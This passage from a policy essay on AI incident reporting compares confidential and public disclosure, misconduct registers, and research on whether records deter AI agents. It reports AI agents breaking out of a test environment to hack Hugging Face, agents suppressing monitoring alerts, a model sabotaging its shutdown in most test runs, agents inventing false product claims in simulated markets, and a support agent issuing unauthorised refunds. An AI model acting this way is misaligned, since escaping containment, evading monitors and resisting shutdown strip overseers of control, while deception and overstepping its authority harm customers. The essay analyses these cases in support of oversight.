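| EU AI Act | Unclear, because nobody was hurt and the damage may not count as serious | No automatic public entry |
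| SAFE | Yes, if OpenAI had been a member | A preliminary report within 30 days, with exceptions |

Even if the event had met California's threshold, the public would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymised mention.

SAFE might not have made much difference in this case. Its 30-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's statement on 21 July, would have fallen on 20 August. METR's report appeared only six days later, and OpenAI published its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

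The scheme would have mattered more for incidents that attracted less attention. Mission Local reports that in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If OpenAI had discovered the hijacking at the time and followed SAFE's timetable, it would have filed a preliminary report by the end of June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. That would have given outsiders a reason to ask how OpenAI was containing its agents.

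### The case for confidentiality

People who favour confidential reports argue that companies will hide their failures if admitting them is expensive. A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company expects a public report to cost it $5 million in lost sales. If it hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case it loses the $5 million anyway and pays a $1 million fine. The expected cost of hiding the incident is

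0.2 × (5 + 1) = $1.2 million.

A company that cared only about money would therefore hide the incident, but it would report in confidence if that cost $500,000 in legal fees and staff time. To make public reporting cheaper than hiding the incident, the government would have to raise the fine above $20 million, because 0.2 × (5 + 20) = 5, or the chance of discovery would have to rise above 5/6, about 83%.

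The pilot's account supports this argument, but confidentiality doesn't guarantee reports. Many hospitals avoided reporting their doctors even to a database that patients can't open, where an entry could still hurt the doctor. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) reviewed reporting systems in several industries and found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The pilot seems to have cared about protection from punishment, and confidentiality was only part of that protection.

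The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. SAFE would require its members to preserve detailed evidence, including the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* says that under SAFE's draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights. A victim's lawyer could therefore demand that evidence in court. A company's own publications can also be used against it. Bonta's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

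Yet OpenAI published both of these after Bonta had announced his investigation, so the prospect of legal trouble didn't stop all disclosure. The company may have withheld other incidents, as Bonta alleges, and outsiders can't know how many it would have disclosed if it had been immune from lawsuits.

The effect on outside investigators is easier to see. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting researchers in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but if an investigator depends on a company's goodwill for access to the next incident, readers should take that into account.

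Another argument against publishing a detailed report is that it could teach attackers how to repeat the incident. That is a good reason to withhold technical details until the company has fixed the weakness, but rarely a reason to withhold the company's name. In METR's report, the stated reason for several redactions was to protect OpenAI's intellectual property, which has little to do with attackers.

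### The case for naming companies

Victims and customers can't protect themselves against an agent if they don't know whose it is. Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Until then, another company that noticed similar activity wouldn't have known whom to contact.

Publishing an incident with the company's name can also lead other companies to disclose their own. Within days of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had broken out in similar ways, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They might have done so anyway, but admitting a failure is probably easier when a competitor has just admitted a worse one. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks. Later that month, OpenAI asked California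 to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing.

Another reason to publish, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that outsiders helped make sense of the event. Academics, sceptics and staff at competing labs publicly asked how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received and how quickly OpenAI had noticed. A confidential report would have gone to a state office that may have had no one able to ask those questions.

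But this was a dramatic break-in with a well-known victim, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long, so it offers little evidence about whether companies would reveal small failures that nobody else had noticed. Researchers would need to compare similar companies under confidential and public reporting rules to find out whether naming companies leads to fewer reports. No such comparison of AI developers exists yet.

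### Combining the two

The invented example suggests requiring public disclosure when an agent harms someone outside the company, and confidential reports when it misbehaves inside a laboratory and does no damage. In the first case the victim may discover the harm, so hiding it is risky and a public rule has a fair chance of working. In the second, perhaps only a few employees know, so a public rule would produce few reports and a confidential one might produce many.

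Aviation already makes a similar distinction, because the pilot's immunity doesn't cover accidents. Under such a rule for AI agents, a company would have to publish a short notice, under its own name, whenever its agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system or causes real harm. It would report near misses to a confidential recipient with no power to punish. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly require a public notice.

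The notice could come in stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would get in the way of stopping an incident, the company should send a simple notice first and the details later. They are discussing reports to the government, but the same schedule would suit public ones. The first notice might give only the company, model, date and type of harm, and the technical details could follow once the weakness was fixed. In the federal file on robotaxi crashes, companies can withhold some details permanently, including the software version. A deadline for releasing redacted details would prevent that here.

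The public could also learn more from confidential reports than it will from California's summaries. If officials gave each developer a permanent code, readers could see that "Developer C" had reported the same failure four times. There are so few large developers that people would probably guess who Developer C was, and the developer might then report fewer incidents. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing a developer's code only after it has reported the same failure several times, when the public's interest in knowing is strongest.

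Dixon and Frase recommend combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports, and reports from the public. This would help catch companies that stay silent, because a researcher or victim could report an incident the developer left out. They also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as transport safety boards do.

METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. An official agency would depend less than METR does on OpenAI's goodwill. With the right legal powers, it could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and response, starting with the irregular activity in May.

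## What the cases share and what changes with AI agents

The human and AI cases differ in who keeps the record and who can read it, but subjects have found ways round almost every one:

| Subject | Who writes the entries | Who reads them | How subjects avoid the record | Best evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial advisers | Firms, advisers, regulators | Employers, regulators, some clients | Expungement, moving to another licence | Misconduct entries rose 8% to 19% where local newspapers closed |
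| Doctors and police officers | Hospitals, insurers, licensing boards; police departments | Employers, licensing boards | Short suspensions, quiet resignations | Doctors became less willing to settle small claims |
| Sex offenders | State officials, police | Police, neighbours | Plea bargains | Publication may deter first offences but encourage repeat ones |
| Trucking companies | Inspectors, the regulator | The regulator, insurers, customers | A new company name | Carriers that screened drivers improved more, but they chose to screen |
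| Restaurants and heart surgeons | Inspectors; state officials | Diners; insurers, some patients | Lenient inspectors; refusing very sick patients | A posted A raised revenue by 5.7%; surgeons took healthier patients |
| Robotaxi companies | The companies | Regulators, researchers, journalists | Redactions, unpublished mileage | Authorities punished Cruise for incomplete reports |
| Makers of facial-analysis software | Outside auditors | The makers, the press | Possible tuning to the test photographs | Error rates fell 18 to 30 points at three named companies |
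| Companies in AI incident catalogues | Volunteers, curators, software | Researchers, engineers, journalists | Keeping failures private | No measured effect of an entry |
| Agents on ERC-8004 | Anyone with an account | Buyers and their software | New identities, fake ratings | None on conduct |
| Developers under incident-reporting laws | The developers | Officials | Narrow legal definitions | None yet |

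The clearest effects came from records that reached people already making a decision, such as diners at a restaurant door. When the subject of a record or its employer writes the entry, as hospitals and robotaxi companies do, the writer has a reason to leave things out. There is much stronger evidence that past misconduct predicts future misconduct than that publishing it prevents more.

An adviser who cheats a client is still the same single person a month later, whereas an AI agent can change in that time and run as many copies at once.

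### What one copy reveals about the others

Copies of a model share the same trained network, so a failure by one is evidence about all of them. Suppose a support model mishandles one conversation in 100,000. A human clerk with that error rate, handling 50 conversations a day, would make a mistake about once every eight years, and that mistake would reveal little about other clerks. A million copies of the model with the same workload would together make 500 mistakes a day.

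Copies don't always behave the same way, though. *How to Count AIs* cites a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Anyone who saw only one of the other 21 runs would have thought the model was safe. The model also resisted less after a small change in wording, when the instruction was to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself".

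### How far behaviour carries over

A deployer can change a model's behaviour a great deal without retraining it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace. When the models were told to win at all costs but also to be honest, between 43% and 93% of the product features they added were false, depending on the model and the wording of the honesty instruction. Warning that lies would damage the seller's reputation brought the rate down to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, but it stayed above 70% for the other two. Merchants with distinctive products invented very little. An entry about a model selling phone cases in a crowded market could therefore mislead someone who wants it to sell antique clocks.

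A developer's newer models can also behave differently from its older ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while its later GPT-5.2 almost always chose the selfish option.

Updates can have effects that the developer doesn't expect. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users excessively. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. The next month, xAI changed the standing instructions for its Grok chatbot, which then brought up a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations.

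Other tendencies persist through a lot of retraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models of the same design on different texts about AI, then gave them identical further training. Afterwards, one model still chose the harmful answer to 34% of test questions, and another to 9%. Two products fine-tuned from the same original model may therefore share a fault.

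An old entry is a good reason to repeat the test that the agent failed, but a buyer can't infer from it whether the new version would fail too.

### An agent that gives away refunds

Suppose a shoe shop uses a support agent that a software firm, the deployer, built on a model from another company, the developer. The agent may refund up to $50 and must ask a human before refunding more. The developer updates the model, and within a week the agent has made dozens of larger refunds to customers who only complained.

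The update may have made the model too eager to please. But the deployer also rewrote the agent's instructions that week, telling it to keep customers happy. Investigators could separate the two by replaying 1,000 saved conversations with each combination of model and instructions. Suppose they count these unauthorised refunds:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 0 | 2 |
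| Updated model | 15 | 40 |

The update alone causes 15 bad refunds and the new instructions alone cause 2. Together they cause 40, so 23 happen only because of the combination. A third cause, not shown in the table, is that the deployer had given the agent a payment tool that accepted any amount. A $50 limit in that tool would have stopped all 40.

The test is possible only if the developer still has the old model and the deployer has kept the conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that both companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give them to investigators on request.

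A buyer would learn different things from the entry depending on whose name was on it:

| Entry names | What a buyer would learn | What the buyer might get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instance | This copy made bad refunds at this shop | Other copies may seem safe |
| The model version | Agents using this version may give in to complaints | An agent with a firm payment limit may seem just as risky |
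| The deployer | This firm let an agent pay out any amount | Other firms' agents on the same model may seem safe |
| The developer | This company released an update that made a model too compliant | Its unrelated models may seem faulty |

The most useful entry would name the model version and the deployer, and state separately what each contributed to the misconduct. A shop choosing a support agent could then ask whether the model has changed and whether the payment tool has a limit.

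### Rules for inheritance, correction and expiry

A new model version should inherit its predecessor's entry, with a label saying that nobody has retested it. The label could come off once the new version passes a fresh set of similar conversations. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure to show that the version fails less than once in 1,000. Someone other than the developer should choose the test conversations, because the developer could otherwise train the model to pass that particular test.

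The finding about the payment tool should stay on the deployer's record even if the deployer switches models, because the next model could misuse the same tool. Other deployers using the faulty version should get a warning but not their own entry, since their agents may have proper limits.

Arbitrators who ruled on corrections to stockbrokers' records often heard only one side. Corrections could be more reliable for AI agents because the developer and the deployer would each have a reason to blame the other. Whenever the developer, the deployer or the shop contests an entry in a register of AI incidents, the register's operator should notify all three, and an independent person with access to the logs should decide the dispute. If that person clears the deployer, the incident should stay on the register without the deployer's name.

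Complaints that nobody has checked need more caution. Yang and colleagues tested a rating system that tolerates a small number of them. In each round, a seller's rating falls by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075),

or by nothing if D is below 0.075. D is the share of complaints, r is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. A seller with 6% complaints loses nothing. The penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large at the top rating as at the bottom, because the researchers assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this system, compared with 89% when it punished every complaint. But an agent that robbed one customer in a hundred could also stay under the threshold, so a register shouldn't apply such tolerance to serious harm.

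Entries about a model version should stay prominent for as long as anyone uses it, and then move to an archive. Entries about a company could lapse after at least a year and at least 300,000 conversations without a repeat. That many conversations would be enough to suggest a failure rate below one in 100,000. Both conditions are needed because a company could satisfy a time limit by barely using its agent, and a popular company might reach the conversation limit within hours.

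### Tying agents to people and telling them apart

In the refund example, everyone knows which companies are involved. Identifying those involved may be harder when one agent hires others that copy themselves and then disappear. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each act by an AI to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into separate actors, each with its own lasting goals.

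They argue that the law needs both, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If an agent pursues a goal that its owner doesn't know about, penalising the owner may come too late to prevent harm. The law would have to give the agent itself a reason to behave, which requires penalising the right agent. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin cares only that one of them succeeds, punishing one won't work either, and the law has to treat them as a single actor.

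It is hard to tell which of these situations a group of AIs resembles. Seventeen copies of an AI might share one goal or each have a different one. An agent might also gradually acquire a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original is left.

Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding this question by creating a legal entity called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and the digital keys that prove an agent is acting for it. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid key as the A-corp's own act, whichever AI did it.

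This solves the thin problem fairly directly, since a victim could trace the key to the A-corp and its owners. The solution to the thick problem is more speculative. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the AI in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that share its goals. An A-corp that shared control with AIs that had other goals would waste its money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act coherently and avoid breaking the law, because fines would leave them less to spend.

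That last step is the weakest. Competition would remove A-corps that waste money, but one that cheats customers without being caught would do well. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so someone could put $1,000 into an A-corp, let it cause $100,000 of damage and then register another. Courts could make the owner pay in some cases, such as fraud or inadequate funding. The public list of owners would help buyers notice that the same person owned both A-corps, unless the owner registered the second in a relative's name.

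*How to Count AIs* answers three other objections:

- AIs may not want or fear anything. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that penalties need only change what AIs do, whether or not AIs feel anything. Whether penalties do that is a question for experiments.
- An AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop obeying. The reply is that A-corps would keep its wealth where courts could see and seize it, that legal profits would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help resist it. This assumes that courts could act before the AI became too powerful.
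- AIs might come to control much of the economy. The reply is that governments could tax A-corps and restrict their activities, and that the wealth might otherwise go to a few AI companies. People would have to keep enough political power to do this.

Other scholars reject the idea more fundamentally. Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think responsibility should stay with humans and the companies that deploy agents.

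An A-corp would be a more durable subject for a misconduct record than an instance, and Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to build up reputations. But as with ERC-8004, a buyer would still need to know which model was operating under the A-corp's name.

### Who could be deterred

The deployer in the refund example is probably the easiest to deter. It could add a payment limit in a day, and it might lose the shop's business if it didn't. The developer could fix the weakness for every customer, but one shop's losses would hardly affect the developer's sales. A public record showing the same weakness at 200 shops would give the developer a stronger reason to act.

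The model has no salary or licence to lose. If the developer retrains it because of bad publicity, the record has influenced the developer. The record could affect the model directly only if it appeared in the model's training data or in its input during a task.

### Whether models behave better when someone is keeping a record

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested the first possibility with five small, openly available models. Each model played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. Half the time, the researchers told the model that they would record its choice and show it to future opponents. Otherwise, they told it the choice was anonymous.

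Recording raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among models trained to reason step by step, and by 3.9 points among models trained mainly to follow instructions. With about 1,000 trials for each group, a difference of 3.9 points could easily be chance. In this game, the models responded much more strongly to other players' records, which helped them decide whom to trust, than to being recorded themselves. They cooperated more often with opponents who had good reputations than with those who had bad ones, by 53 points in the first group and 37 in the second.

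Tewolde and colleagues compared records with other ways of encouraging cooperation. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games. On their scale, 0% is the result if everyone is selfish and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Single game, no record | 7% |
| New partners, with a detailed history of past games | 23% |
| New partners, with a short history of their own actions | 32% |
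| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Contracts that pay players for cooperating | 80% |

The figures for records are uncertain by 10 to 14 points either way, so the detailed history may not be worse than the short one, though both did much less than contracts. Fear of a bad reputation may not explain the improvement from records either. In a follow-up test with the prisoner's dilemma, records worked better when the game was likely to end sooner, even though players then had less reason to protect their reputations. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no history. If agents in a real market behaved like that, a cheat would gain by starting again under a new name.

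Money seems to deter cheating better than ratings alone. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. Judging by their answers to questions asked before they acted, all the sellers planned to cheat near the end of the game when only ratings restrained them, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. The sellers may have got some of these plans from the questions themselves.

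The researchers then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit, which a buyer could win by proving that a claim was false. If buyers challenge a fraction q of false claims, a dishonest seller that has offered a deposit expects to make 6 − 8q dollars, which is less than the honest seller's $4 when q exceeds one quarter. Sales of misdescribed products fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of sales to 3%.

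The size of that effect depends heavily on the set-up. In later tests, Lei and colleagues put sellers under financial pressure and let them talk to one another. Markets with only ratings then had 7 to 10 such sales per run, fewer than the market with deposits had in the first test. When the pressure came from a price war, deposits made little difference.

Yang and colleagues tried to find out what makes a model respond to a falling rating. They compared four groups of AI merchants:

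1. no penalty for false claims, and no reminder
2. no penalty, but a general reminder that didn't mention reputation
3. a penalty to the merchant's rating and sales, with the same general reminder
4. the penalty, with a reminder after each fall in the rating to reconsider what might have caused it

The first three groups behaved almost identically, so losing reputation and sales made hardly any difference on its own. The share of false claims was lower in the fourth group than in the second, by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

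Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. That isn't clear, because no group received the fourth group's reminder without also facing a penalty. They also report that a reminder in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The reminder may therefore explain most of the fourth group's honesty, with the fall in the rating serving only to trigger it.

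The effect also depended on memory. Merchants that didn't keep the reminder started lying again once their rating recovered. A new copy of an agent, with no memory of what happened to the last one, would presumably not be deterred either. Merchants told in advance that false claims would reduce their sales often mentioned this in their reasoning, but about half of the features they added were still false.

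The penalty still protected buyers, because sellers with low ratings sold less. AI buyers may not always penalize sellers this way. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 sellers got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds because the AI buyers focused mostly on price.

For now, a public record seems unlikely to deter a model unless the deployer shows it the record and tells it to take the record into account. A deployer willing to do that could also limit the agent's permissions, which would be more dependable.

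### When the record becomes training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include news and databases about AI failures. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people might learn to do the same.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training four fairly small models from scratch. One read ordinary internet text and another read text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a harmful and a harmless action in thousands of imagined situations. The table shows how often it chose the harmful one:

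| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Texts about AI clearly can affect a model, but the documents about bad behaviour had a small effect given how many there were. They made up about 1% of the training text, with nearly 2,800 documents for each situation they covered, and they made no difference in other situations. After the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained with these documents chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, some models given such documents only late in training stayed worse.

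A public misconduct record would contain far less text than the documents about bad behaviour. If each of the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,700 incidents took up 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the database would contain 3.4 million tokens. The documents contained more than 5 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Press coverage of the incidents would add text, but much of it would exist without the database.

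The improvement from removing discussion of AI doesn't show that incident records do harm. The filter removed about 9% of all documents, including fiction about evil machines and ordinary articles about AI. The models were also far less capable than current ones, and choosing between two written answers bears little resemblance to an agent's work.

The good examples had a large benefit, and many of those documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action and decided against it. As a simple precaution, a register could add to each entry a short account of what the agent should have done. In the refund example, the agent should have passed the complaint to a human. These accounts would also help engineers, but nobody has tested whether they would improve models trained on the register.
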